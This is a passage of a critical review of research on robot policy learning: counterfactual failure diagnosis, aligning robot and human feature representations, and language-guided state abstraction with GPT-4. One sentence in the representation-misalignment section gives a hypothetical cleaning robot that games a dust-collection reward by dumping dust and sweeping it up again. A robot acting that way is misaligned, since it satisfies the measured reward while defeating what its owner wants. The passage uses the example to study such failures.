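Participants also had to notice when a counterfactual was not a valid solution, such as a run that reaches a red object when the instruction is "go to the blue object". When the feature was relevant, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly between the relevant and irrelevant versions of the tasks (p < .001), so they weren't just calling every feature irrelevant.

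The other 21% of answers would teach a robot the wrong task. Suppose the owner of a VIMA robot wants it to put green objects on the goal, but the robot was trained only with red ones and fails. The search finds that the policy succeeds when the object is red, and the owner mistakenly says that colour doesn't matter. The system then makes a version of the demonstration for each of the 81 colours. In 80 of them, the robot moves an object the owner doesn't want moved.

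After fine-tuning, the robot will probably put the green object on the goal, so the owner will report a success and the process will stop. The mistake may only show up when a red object is on the table and the robot moves that too.

The opposite mistake, calling an irrelevant feature relevant, is less serious. The robot may fail again when the colour changes, but the owner will see the failure and can correct it. Peng and colleagues do not say how often people made this mistake.

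The 79% figure is also imprecise. If half of the 160 tasks with a changed object or a new distractor were relevant versions, it comes from about 80 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Mistakes also add up when a task has several relevant features. At 79% per question, someone would answer all three of three independent questions correctly only about half the time.

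The researchers assigned each participant's preferences. The instruction "go to the blue object" already makes clear that colour matters, so the mistakes are more likely to reflect inattention or confusion about the question than uncertainty about preferences. Robot owners know their own wishes better, but they may never have considered whether colour matters to them. Peng and colleagues conclude that people have preferences that a task description can leave out, which is plausible, but their experiment can't show this because the preferences were assigned.

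### Fine-tuning with simulated answers

To find out whether better diagnoses lead to better policies, Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the features to vary in the copies:

| Condition | Features varied |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | Random choice from all features |
| People without counterfactuals | The correct feature as often as people identified it, otherwise random |
| People with counterfactuals | The correct feature as often as people identified it, otherwise random |
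| Perfect feedback | Always the correct feature |

They tested each fine-tuned policy on 10 tasks that fitted what the person was supposed to want. More accurate feedback produced better policies.

No participant's individual answers went into this training. The researchers took the accuracy from the user study and simulated people who were right at that rate. If $q$ is the accuracy, the expected performance is

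$$q \cdot S_{\text{correct}} + (1 - q) \cdot S_{\text{random}}$$

where $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the policy's performance after the system varies the correct feature, and $S_{\text{random}}$ is its performance after the system varies a random one. Suppose these are 9 and 3 successes out of 10. People who are right 30% of the time would then get 4.8 successes on average, and people who are right 80% of the time would get 7.8.

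If varying the correct feature works better than varying a random one, the more accurate group must do better on average. The fine-tuning experiment therefore measures how valuable a correct diagnosis is, but it doesn't test again whether people can give one. Real mistakes may also follow a pattern. If most people blame the most conspicuous object, the system will keep varying that object, and the result could be better or worse than with random mistakes.

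The comparison covered only irrelevant changes, so it left out the tasks in which people accepted a counterfactual they should have rejected. In those tasks, the copies would teach the robot something wrong. The comparison also assumed that anyone who found the irrelevant feature would call it irrelevant.

### Can people tell by watching?

Other studies suggest that watching a policy can reveal what it responds to, but not reliably. It depends largely on how visibly the feature affects the policy's behaviour. Olson and colleagues tried hiding other things from their *Space Invaders* agent before they settled on the player's ship. When they covered half the screen, the agent played only in the other half. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of its time under the barriers. People could easily notice these flaws, so the researchers chose a subtler one. This choice partly explains why nobody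 could name the flaw from the videos.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested 81 people with three *Pac-Man* agents, each of which relied heavily on a different object: blue ghosts, power pills or ordinary ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five still images with the action it chose in each, then named up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point for each agent if they named the right object and no wrong ones.

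People who saw only the original images scored 0.8 out of 3 on average. Choosing at random would give about 0.3, so they had learned something from the agent's behaviour. Counterfactual images made with Olson and colleagues' method raised the average to 1.18, and those from a newer method to 1.65. Neither kind helped people choose the better agent for a particular goal.

Some of this gain may come from the way Huber and colleagues excluded participants. They recruited 30 people per group and kept all 30 in the group without counterfactuals, but only 23 in the group with the newer method. One reason for exclusion, never looking at the counterfactuals, could only apply to the groups that had them, so the remaining participants in those groups may have been more careful on average.

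Behaviour can also mislead people. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, a 2026 study of game characters, 30 people read lists of a character's actions and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced them. They were right in 68% of 900 judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. For half of the 30 items, at least 80% of answers were correct, but for five items, more than 60% were wrong. The lists contained only broad action labels, and a video might have given people more information.

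Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 39 people to predict the routes of two simulated robots after watching demonstrations. They predicted significantly better for a taxi that had to weigh detours against driving through mud than for a robot that could pick up a skateboard to save energy. The skateboard robot's options differed less in total reward, so its choices were harder to predict. Asking people to explain their predictions or correct faulty demonstrations made no significant difference, though with only 12 to 14 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both robots followed the best policy for their rewards, so participants didn't have to work out why a robot had failed.

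The closest evidence for physical robots comes from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), in which 12 people watched a robot arm move and often misidentified the feature it was uncertain about. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) assume that watching a robot reveals little about what went wrong inside its policy, so they use software to analyse the policy's internal activity instead.

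One study found no benefit from counterfactuals. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, showed 60 people car crashes from a driving simulator. Half saw which of the car's earlier actions could have been changed to prevent the crash, and the other half also saw what the car should have done instead. Both groups then diagnosed new crashes without explanations. They identified the right action about equally often (42.2% in the first group and 42.6% in the second) and rarely found a way to prevent the crash (18.5% and 17.0%). Those who had seen the alternatives were still significantly more confident that they understood the car's behaviour.

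Gajcin and Dusparic's finding does not directly contradict Peng and colleagues' result. Gajcin and Dusparic changed the car's actions, not the scene, and tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new failures. An owner using DFA, by contrast, can look at the counterfactual while answering. The increase in confidence is still a concern, because DFA has no means of detecting a confident wrong answer and will train the robot on it.

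## Representation misalignment between people and robots

DFA looks for a faulty feature only after the robot has failed. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that robots should learn which features people care about before they learn the task. Four of its five authors also worked on DFA, and its preprint appeared in 2023, the same year as DFA.

A representation is the set of features, explicit or learned, that a person or robot uses to interpret a task. The researchers reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and concluded that many failures come from a mismatch between the person's representation and the robot's. They found little work that addressed the mismatch directly, so their paper is partly a survey and partly a proposal.

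Their argument starts from the assumption, behind ordinary training, that a person demonstrating a task acts on the features they care about. The robot has to connect those actions to its own features, and if these leave out something that guided the person, it may learn the wrong policy. Rewards have the same weakness. A cleaning robot whose only feature is the amount of dust it collects can score well by dumping the dust on the floor and sweeping it up again.

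Bobu and colleagues also expect their approach to reduce teaching, because a representation is smaller than a task and several tasks can share it. Once a robot has learned to track how far a mug is tilted, for example, it could use that feature for coffee, soup or paint.

### The formal objective

The paper sets four criteria for a good representation:

- It captures everything relevant to the task.
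- It captures nothing irrelevant.
- The robot can learn it with little human time and effort.
- People can understand it.

The researchers then define the best robot representation as the one most similar to the person's:

$$\phi_R^* = \arg\max_{\phi_R} \psi(\phi_R, \phi_H)$$

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \lVert F^\top \phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H) \rVert_2^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

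- $\mathbf{s}$ is a sequence of states of the world, and the sum covers all possible sequences.
- $\mathbf{o}_R$ and $\mathbf{o}_H$ are what the robot and the person observe of that sequence, through cameras or eyes.
- $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ turn those observations into the robot's features and the person's features.
- $F$ is a table of weights that translates the robot's features into the person's. Each translated feature is a weighted sum of the robot's features.
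- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ adds up the squared differences between the translation and the person's actual features.
- $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is the number of dimensions in the robot's representation.
- $\lambda$ is the cost of each dimension, which the designer chooses.
- $\psi$ is the alignment score. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

The squared differences penalise missing features, and the count of dimensions penalises surplus ones. The restriction to weighted sums represents ease of learning, because a robot would need many more labelled examples from the person to fit a complicated translation. Understandability has no term of its own, but Bobu and colleagues argue that a good translation provides it with little extra work, since the robot can show people examples labelled with the translated features.

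### A mug's colour, position and tilt

Suppose a person cares about a mug's position and tilt, but the robot tracks its colour and position. Each feature is either −1 or +1, standing for left or right, upright or tilted, and blue or red. If each sequence is a single moment, there are eight possible scenes.

The best $F$ copies position across without error. Neither colour nor position predicts tilt, so the best guess for tilt is 0, which is wrong by 1 in every scene. The total error is 8. With $\lambda = 1$, the possible feature sets score as follows:

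| Robot tracks | Fault | Error | Cost of dimensions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, position | Tilt missing, colour surplus | 8 | 2 | −10 |
| Position | Tilt missing | 8 | 1 | −9 |
| Colour, position, tilt | Colour surplus | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Position, tilt | None | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The penalty is 8 for missing tilt and 1 for including surplus colour. The designer sets this balance by choosing $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were above 8, the robot would score better without tilt. When Bobu and colleagues applied the formula to earlier experiments, they set $\lambda$ to 0.0001, which gives a surplus feature almost no penalty. Yet a surplus colour feature makes a robot fail when someone changes the colour of a mug.

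The result also depends on which scenes the sum includes. Suppose it includes only four scenes, in which every red mug is tilted and every blue one is upright. $F$ can then use colour as a substitute for tilt, so the error falls to 0 and the robot with the wrong features scores −2, as high as the robot with the right ones. The formula avoids this by summing over all possible scenes, but an engineer can only test a sample of them.

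Weighted sums can fail even when the robot has all the information. If a person minds tilt only on the right, where the laptop is, their feature could be +1 for a tilted mug on the right, −1 for an upright one there and 0 for any mug on the left. No weighted sum of position and tilt reproduces this feature. The best weighted sum is half the tilt, which leaves an error of 2.

More fundamentally, the score doesn't measure how the policy uses its features. With all three features available, the best $F$ gives colour a weight of zero, but a policy trained on the same features could still depend heavily on colour if all its demonstrations used red mugs.

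### Types of representation

Bobu and colleagues compare four types of representation. One is the embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network learns to compute from the robot's observations. Unlike the entries in a feature set, the individual numbers don't have to mean anything to a person.

| Type | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the raw observations | Discards nothing | Very large, hard to interpret, and may need thousands of demonstrations per task |
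| Feature set: a list of separate measurements | Compact and readable | Someone must specify or teach each feature, and the list may be incomplete |
| Embedding learned without human labels | Little work for the user | May not match anything people care about |
| Embedding learned with human input | More likely to contain relevant features | More work for the user |
| Graph: objects or events and the links between them | Readable, and can represent relations such as "on top of" | Laborious to build, and may be incomplete |

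Raw observations score badly because they have many dimensions and a weighted sum of pixels is unlikely to give a mug's tilt in every kitchen. An 80-by-80-pixel colour image contains 19,200 numbers, each of which counts as a dimension. Embeddings are much smaller, but engineers who train them without human labels have to choose a substitute task, such as reconstructing the image. The network may then keep the tablecloth's pattern, which helps reconstruct the image, and lose a slight tilt of the mug. The researchers conclude that better structure improves alignment but always takes human effort, whether that effort goes into demonstrations, features or substitute tasks.

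Only a few experiments were found that measured alignment, and none that included graphs. Tucker and colleagues found that embeddings trained with human data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In an earlier study by Bobu and colleagues, feature sets that people taught one feature at a time had about a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. These results support the claim that good features help, but they also mean that a robot can lose the benefit if people teach the features badly.

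### Alignment with people in image recognition

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have long compared representations. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) brings this work together with machine learning and defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Researchers may want to measure this agreement, map two representations into a common space, or change one system to make it more like the other.

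Two systems' representations can be compared even if the systems don't have matching parts. In one study, neuroscientists showed the same pictures to monkeys and people and recorded their brain activity with different instruments. For each species, they calculated how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed. They could then compare the two sets of differences without matching individual neurons.

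Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied whether agreement between human and model representations is useful. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. They compared the representations of 491 image-recognition networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people.

Their theory predicts a U-shaped relationship. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering yes-or-no questions about which known objects it most resembles. If $\epsilon$ is the share of these questions on which the student's own representation would give the opposite answer, each answer carries this much usable information, in bits:

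$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to $1/C$. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none, and with 30% about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. At 90% the student needs 1.9 times as many, the same as at 10%, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them all.

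The experiments matched the predicted shape. The networks most similar to people learned new categories best, and the least similar generally did better than those in the middle. The pattern also appeared in tests with unusual images. These are average accuracies for groups of five networks, using one of the study's three measures of alignment:

| Alignment with people | Photos chosen to fool networks | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
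|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Near the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

High alignment may therefore be enough for robustness but not necessary for it, and a small increase from a low level could make a system worse. But comparing the extreme groups exaggerates the relationship. Across all the networks, the correlation between distance from average alignment and accuracy on these images was only 0.11 to 0.24. This distance explained about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category, and less when the new images were unlike those used to measure alignment.

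The explanation for the low-alignment end of the U is also uncertain. In the theory, performance is worst at 50% agreement, but the experiment measured distance from the average network. A network whose representation is unrelated to people's should agree with them about half the time by chance, and only a systematically reversed one would agree much less often. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that one family of networks, BEiT, had very low alignment and strong few-shot learning, so the design of particular networks may explain some of the pattern.

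These results give only indirect support for aligning robots. The networks classified pictures and didn't control anything, and the human judgements were group averages. A robot has to work for a particular owner, who may care about colour when most people don't.

### Finding out what a person represents

The formula requires the person's features, but nobody can observe them directly. Bobu and colleagues scored the earlier experiments against known "ground truth" features, one to four at a time. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves out the hardest part of using the formula in someone's home, which is finding out what that person's features are.

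Researchers can infer parts of a person's representation from behaviour. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe experiments in which people judge similarity, reproduce rhythms from memory or adjust a face with a slider, and their choices gradually reveal what they expect. The results can depend on which examples the researchers use and how they measure similarity. People's representations also change with context and attention, so there may be no single fixed $\phi_H$ for the robot to match.

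When asked outright, none of the five participants in the DFA pilot did better than chance at listing the relevant features. Bobu and colleagues want tools that let people inspect and correct a robot's representation before deployment, arguing that "a human should know what they want the robot to do". But people may well know what they want without being able to list the features it depends on.

The researchers' more promising suggestion is to ask people easier questions. For example, people could rank several movements by how strongly they show a feature, describe the feature in words or indicate it with their gaze. The robot could also look for signs that its features are incomplete. If no set of weights explains a person's corrections, a feature may be missing, or the person may have made a mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that robots often can't tell which. More data would average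 out the mistakes, but a robot that has to notice the problem while it is working can't wait to collect more.

People in the same household may also care about different features. The paper suggests combining everyone's features, aligning with each person separately, or starting with the combined set and then specialising it. A combined set would include mug colour because it matters to the person who owns the red mug, but colour would be unnecessary when the robot works for someone else.

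### Features that people never notice

Robots need some information that people rarely think about. A robot needs to know how slippery a mug is to choose its grip, and it needs the camera's angle to convert a position in the image into an arm movement. If the person's representation contains neither, the formula counts both as surplus. Adding friction to a representation of position and tilt lowers the score from −2 to −3, just as adding colour does.

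In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with tables of different heights, removing the arm's position from the policy's input helped at new heights, but correcting the position reading helped more on the highest table. The input was useful, but the policy had learned to use it in a way that worked at only one height.

Bobu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that a robot may have a more complete representation than the person, perhaps because it can see a tool that the person can't, and could use labelled examples to teach the person what they're missing. Sucholutsky and Griffiths likewise warn against copying human representations in fields such as protein folding, where people's intuitions help little. But an owner who wants a cup of coffee shouldn't have to learn about friction coefficients. It would be simpler to apply the formula only to the features that define what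 the person wants, and let the robot use other information to carry it out.

### The right features and the wrong behaviour

Two people can care about the same features and want opposite things. One may want the mug near the edge of the table, within reach, while the other wants it far from the edge, away from a toddler. A robot that tracks position has the right feature for both but still has to learn which way to move the mug. This is consistent with Bobu and colleagues' claim, which is only that a good representation makes it possible to express the person's objective. The robot must then learn the task, and it can still get the weights wrong or drop the mug.

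Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two systems with very different representations can behave identically, just as two different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list. In the red-mug example, "go left" and "go to the mug" match in all ten demonstrations. Good behaviour in familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence that the robot relies on the same features as the person. However, a mismatch that never affects behaviour may not matter to the owner.

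Representation misalignment is most useful as an explanation when changing one feature restores the desired behaviour, as in DFA's counterfactuals. It is less useful when a policy has the right features but was trained on too few demonstrations, or when the gripper is too weak. Attributing every failure to misalignment would make the explanation impossible to test.

### How the term has changed

Recent papers use similar words for different problems. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses "misalignment" for robot behaviour that violates the values of the people affected or of society, even when the user means no harm. One example is a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes the crisps. The paper also counts correct behaviour "for the wrong internal reasons" as misalignment, which is closer to Bobu and colleagues' concern.

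Other researchers align representations of human bodies and robot bodies. *HARP-VLA* (2026) trains a network to give similar embeddings to videos of a person and a robot doing the same task, so that robots can learn from human videos. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) matches individual moments in such videos. Aligning these representations wouldn't show that the robot tracks what its owner cares about, because the person in the video only demonstrates the task.

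*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) narrows the original concern to the features in the robot's reward function. It defines representation misalignment as occurring when these features fail to capture what the user cares about because some are missing, irrelevant or defined at the wrong level of generality. The robot learns the features from the user's spoken or written corrections and the weights from demonstrations. Since the features only define the reward, the robot can use friction or camera angle to plan its movements without treating them as part of what the user wants.

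## Language-guided state abstraction before training

Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot should have the right features before it learns a task, but people who list features by hand often choose too many or too few. In language-guided abstraction (LGA), a 2024 method by Peng and colleagues, the person only has to give an instruction such as "bring me the mug". A language model picks out the features the instruction depends on, and software hides everything else in the robot's images before training starts. The reduced description of the scene that remains is called a state abstraction.

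### From an instruction to a mask

LGA builds the abstraction in three steps:

1. Software turns the camera image into a list of named features, such as each object's name and its position in the image.
2. The language model keeps the features that matter for the instruction and drops the others.
3. Software turns the shortened list back into an image. In the simulated experiments this is a mask, in which every pixel of a relevant object is 1 and every other pixel is 0.

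The policy learns from the masks by behaviour cloning, with the same squared error as before except that the mask replaces the camera image:

$$L(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\psi(\hat{f}(s_i, \ell_i)) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the instruction, and $\hat{f}$ is the three steps that turn the image $s_i$ into a mask. The more common approach gives the policy the image and the instruction directly, as $\pi_\psi(s_i, \ell_i)$. If every demonstration has the same instruction, the policy cannot learn what the words mean. LGA's policy never receives the instruction, because the language model has already used it to determine what the mask shows. A new instruction produces a new mask, so the policy doesn't have to interpret unfamiliar words.

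In the example of ten demonstrations with a red mug on the left, the instruction "bring me the mug" would produce ten masks, each showing a white mug shape on a black background. The policy can't learn "go to the red thing" from these masks because they contain no colour, but it can still learn "go left" because the mug is always on the left. LGA removes irrelevant objects and their appearance, but someone still has to vary the positions. Peng and colleagues did this by placing objects at random in one of four locations.

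Hiding the instruction also prevents a single policy from distinguishing between tasks that involve the same object. "Pick up the mug" and "turn the mug round", for example, give the same mask. In their main experiments, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used demonstrations to show what to do with the object. They consider it an advantage to specify the object in language and the movement by demonstration, because the object is easy to name, while a movement such as a 125-degree rotation is easier to show than to describe.

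### One question per shape and texture

The simulated tasks use VIMA, the tabletop simulator from the DFA experiments. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full list of object types and textures (including plain colours) and told it that it was helping to design training scenes for a robot arm. They asked it about one candidate at a time, such as whether the target object for the instruction "bring me the heart" could have the colour "tiger". GPT-4 reasoned step by step before answering "yes" or "no".

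With 29 types and 81 textures, there are 110 questions per instruction. (The list in the study materials has 83 textures, so the number may have been 112.) Asking about every combination of type and texture would take more than 20 times as many questions.

The shortcut limits what the answers can express. Any accepted type can go with any accepted texture, so an instruction to fetch red hearts or blue stars would also allow blue hearts. Some instructions also depend on what else is on the table. In one task, the robot had to bring the letter on the table that comes first in the alphabet. Whether E is the right letter depends on whether A is there too, so a single yes or no for E isn't enough.

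The accepted features determine both the training scenes and what the mask shows. To create the scenes, the researchers drew the target's type and texture at random from the accepted lists, and an automatic demonstrator then performed the task. If the lists are too short, the robot never practises with some valid targets, and its mask hides them. Lists that are too long require more demonstrations to cover.

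In a second version, LGA-HILL, a person sees GPT-4's answers and can add or remove features before training. ("HILL" refers to the human in the loop.)

### A consonant with a warm colour

To score the methods, three of the researchers wrote a reference answer for each task and drew the test scenes from it. For "bring me a consonant with a warm color on it", the reference answer and GPT-4's answer contain the same five letters: G, M, R, T and V. Their textures differ much more:

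| Texture | Reference answer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark red | Yes | Yes |
| Dark red and green stripe | Yes | Yes |
| Dark red and purple stripe | Yes | No |
| Red and green polka dot | Yes | No |
| Tiger | Yes | No |
| Brick | Yes | No |
| Red | No | Yes |
| Polka dot, no colour named | No | Yes |

As printed, the reference answer covers 37 textures. GPT-4 accepted 22 textures, and only 16 of them are among the 37. The reference includes dark red but not plain red, which is almost certainly a mistake in the paper. Adding the plain warm colours and the lighter stripes would bring it to 48 textures, of which GPT-4 accepted 21, so GPT-4 missed more than half in either case.

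People could reasonably disagree about some of these differences, such as whether wood, which is in the reference answer, is a warm colour. Others are plainly mistakes, since GPT-4 accepted dark red with green and dark red with blue but rejected dark red with purple, although all three striped textures contain the same red. The researchers asked about each texture separately, so nothing made the answers consistent. GPT-4 was also given only the textures' names, while the study's participants saw pictures.

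GPT-4 made clearer errors on the task "bring me a vowel that has multiple colors on it". It accepted plain yellow, dark yellow and dark green, none of which is multicoloured. It also accepted the yellow swirl but rejected the red one. If a plain yellow E and a striped A were both on the table, the mask would show both, and the robot might fetch the wrong letter. The researchers used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

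For "something to drink water out of", the reference answer is a bowl, a container or a pan. GPT-4 left out the pan, as many people would. If the researchers chose test targets evenly from these three objects, the target was a pan in about a third of the test scenes. The mask would hide the pan, so the policy would have to guess where it was, and this would count as a failure.

The reference answers therefore define relevance for these experiments, and they contain errors. For "rotate something to drink water out of", the printed answer allows only four reddish textures, which were probably copied by mistake from the answer for the red heart. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the specification has to come from the user. A high score in their experiments shows that a policy does what three researchers meant by an instruction, which may differ from what another user means by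 it.

### Time saved, and what people did with the answers

The researchers recruited 18 people aged 22 to 44 from the MIT community and paid them $30 each. In one condition, participants typed or pasted the relevant types and textures into an empty file. In the other, the file already contained GPT-4's answers. Everyone did both conditions with the same instructions, and half, chosen at random, started with the empty file.

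Participants finished significantly faster with the pre-filled answers (p < .001 on every task, in a within-participant test). Policies performed similarly whether they were trained on lists from people alone, GPT-4 alone or people editing GPT-4's answers.

Some of the time saved comes from the file format. Any texture will do for "bring me the heart", so a participant who started with an empty file had to paste in the name of every texture. An "any texture" button would have done this in a second. The result shows that editing a list is faster than writing one in this format, but that may not hold for an owner who can say "the texture doesn't matter".

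The pre-filled answers may also have made people less likely to give the answer they would have chosen themselves. The instructions told participants that they could change GPT-4's answers "or accept them without change". Plain yellow is fairly easy to spot among the multicoloured textures, but finding a missing texture means checking the full list. Similarly, someone who sees "bowl, container" may never think of the pan.

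Peng and colleagues don't report how often participants changed an answer or whether the changes brought the lists closer to the reference. Since LGA-HILL performed about as well as LGA, people's edits seem to have made little difference to the policies. Participants may have accepted wrong answers, or corrected mistakes that rarely mattered in the 20 test scenes for each task. The study collected data that could help separate these explanations. If the same person included the pan in their own list but accepted GPT-4's list without it, that would be good evidence of anchoring.

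The researchers still recommend human editing for high-stakes decisions and personal preferences. Anchoring would also do the most harm in these cases, because a language model lacks information such as the fact that one owner never drinks from the metal cup.

### Fewer demonstrations

The experiments compared LGA with ordinary behaviour cloning and with partial versions of itself:

| Policy | What it receives |
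|---|---|
| LGA | The mask |
| LGA-S | The mask and the camera image |
| LGA-L | An encoding of the relevant features, in words |
| Behaviour cloning with noise | The camera image and the encoded instruction |
| Behaviour cloning with segmentation | The camera image and a segmentation of the objects |

In nine of the 13 tasks the arm put an object on a pallet, in two it rotated an object, and in two it swept a block past an obstacle. The researchers trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each policy in 20 scenes. At every number of demonstrations, policies that used a list of relevant features succeeded more often on average than both kinds of behaviour cloning.

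With 20 scenes, a success rate of 80% on a single task has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The average over 13 tasks has a margin of about 5 points if the scenes are the only source of random variation, but it can hide large differences between tasks, such as a high score for "heart" and a low one for the warm-coloured consonant.

The comparison with segmentation suggests that outlining objects isn't enough and that much of the benefit comes from selecting the relevant ones. It's unclear whether LGA uses the mask alone. The paper's main text says it does, but the appendix describes a network that takes both the mask and the original image, which is the design of LGA-S.

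### New textures, distractors and ambiguous commands

For four of the tasks, the researchers trained policies on 50 demonstrations that covered only some of the relevant textures, such as red and blue. They then tested each policy in 20 scenes with a new texture, such as pink, or with an added distractor. LGA and LGA-S both did better than behaviour cloning with noise.

This result follows almost directly from the design. A red heart and a pink heart in the same place have identical masks, so a policy that receives only the mask can't respond to the difference. Distractors don't appear in the mask. The experiment shows that a policy works well when the mask is right. But the simulator supplied perfect outlines and object names, whereas in a real kitchen the software might not recognise the pink heart.

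The baseline was also not well suited to this test. The added noise disturbs the demonstrated movements, which helps a policy recover from small errors but does not prepare it for a new colour. A policy trained on recoloured copies of the demonstrations would have been a stronger baseline, but the researchers did not include one.

LGA-S is the more informative case because its policy was more robust than behaviour cloning even though its input still included the colours and distractors in the camera image. LGA-L did worse than both versions with a mask. That isn't surprising if it received no image, as the paper's wording suggests, because a description of the target doesn't include its location.

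The last simulated experiment tested ambiguous commands. During training, each scene contained only one possible target, such as a tomato or an apple, so a policy could ignore the instruction and go to whatever was there. In the test scenes both objects appeared, and the instruction was either familiar ("bring me a tomato") or new ("bring me a fruit"). LGA's policies did better than behaviour cloning with noise on all three tasks.

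For "bring me a tomato", the mask removes the apple, so the scene looks like one from training. For "bring me a fruit", both objects should stay in the mask, and the policy has to choose between two shapes after training with one. The researchers averaged the results for familiar and new instructions, so the figures don't show how well the policy handled the second instruction.

### One demonstration on Spot

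Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Its two tasks were to bring someone a piece of fruit and to put a drink in a recycling bin. For each task, a person steered the robot through a single demonstration. Image-recognition software then outlined and named the objects in the front camera's view, and the language model chose the relevant ones. The policy predicted the whole sequence of actions from the first image.

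The researchers then changed the scene, for example by replacing a drinks can with a water bottle and adding distractors such as brushes and drills. They report that the robot completed both tasks consistently but give no number of trials or success rate. Most failures occurred when the software found an object but described it badly. This is a serious weakness for LGA, because describing a water bottle as a "cylinder" gives the language model no basis for keeping it.

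It is also unclear how much the policy learned about position. A network trained on one demonstration can fit it perfectly by always reaching for the same spot. The researchers would have to report trials with the bottle in a different place to show that the arm follows the highlighted object. The policy uses only the first image, so the robot can't adjust if someone moves the bottle while the robot is walking to it.

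### Features that are hard to name

LGA assumes that software can outline every relevant feature and that someone can put it into words. The researchers say relative position, for example, is hard to include. A person might want the mug close to the edge of the table but not too close, and a mask of the mug and table doesn't mark the right distance. LGA also can't represent features of a whole movement, such as its speed, because it works with features of individual scenes.

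*Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics*, a 2024 MIT News article on LGA and two related projects, also says that some behaviours can't be explained in language and that the researchers were considering visual interfaces as a supplement.

In the sweeping tasks, a binary mask also doesn't distinguish the block from the pan it must not touch. Both are relevant, so both appear as 1, and the policy has to learn from their shapes which to push and which to avoid. Peng and colleagues suggest that a map with graded values could mark areas to avoid.

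### Masks that keep more of the scene

Later work has mostly tried to make mistakes in the mask easier to correct. If LGA's language model drops the wrong object, a policy that receives only the masked state can't recover it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that learn a reward function from demonstrations. In the paper, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe their positions and rotations. For the instruction "stay away from the laptop", a language model should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop and mark everything else as irrelevant.

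The robot keeps all 19 numbers, but training adds a penalty whenever an irrelevant one affects the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1 - m_j)\,\left| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell) \right|\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the demonstrations, and the sums cover each state $s$ in a demonstration and each number $j$ in that state. The mask value $m_j$ is 1 if the number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The state $s^{(j)}$ is $s$ with random noise added to number $j$, and $r$ is the learned reward given the instruction $\ell$. Suppose the reward model has wrongly learned to multiply the table's position by 2. Noise of 0.5 changes the reward by 1, which adds 1 to the penalty, so training will push that weight towards zero. A second constant sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the demonstrations.

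If the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, the penalty discourages the robot from using the laptop's position, but the robot can still learn the preference from enough demonstrations that steer around the laptop. If the software had deleted the laptop's position, no number of demonstrations would help. The approach also makes relative position easier to handle, because the language model only has to mark the laptop as relevant and the reward model can work out the distance.

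Hwang and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The method also uses demonstrations to clarify vague instructions such as "stay away".

*RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) makes a similar change for camera images. Its masks mark where the image-processing network should look but leave every pixel available. The masks come in a fixed order, and the network learns a separate meaning for each position. The object to move and the goal can therefore have different masks, which would solve the problem with the block and the pan. The policy also receives the written instruction. During training, however, the masks still come from the simulator's perfect outlines. *LENS* (2026), which paints irrelevant objects out of the images for an already trained policy, also relies on the simulator for object locations.

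Some instructions need more than a mask. *PEEK* (2025) describes a robot that could stack cubes but often ignored the order, for example putting the blue cube on the red one when told to do the reverse. Both cubes are relevant either way, so a mask of the relevant objects can't show which goes on top. *PEEK* adds a path for the gripper, drawn by a model that takes both images and text. Learning to predict paths also improved the masks. Their overlap with the correct masks, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, rose from 0.57 to 0.68. A perfect match would score 1, so the masks still had substantial errors.

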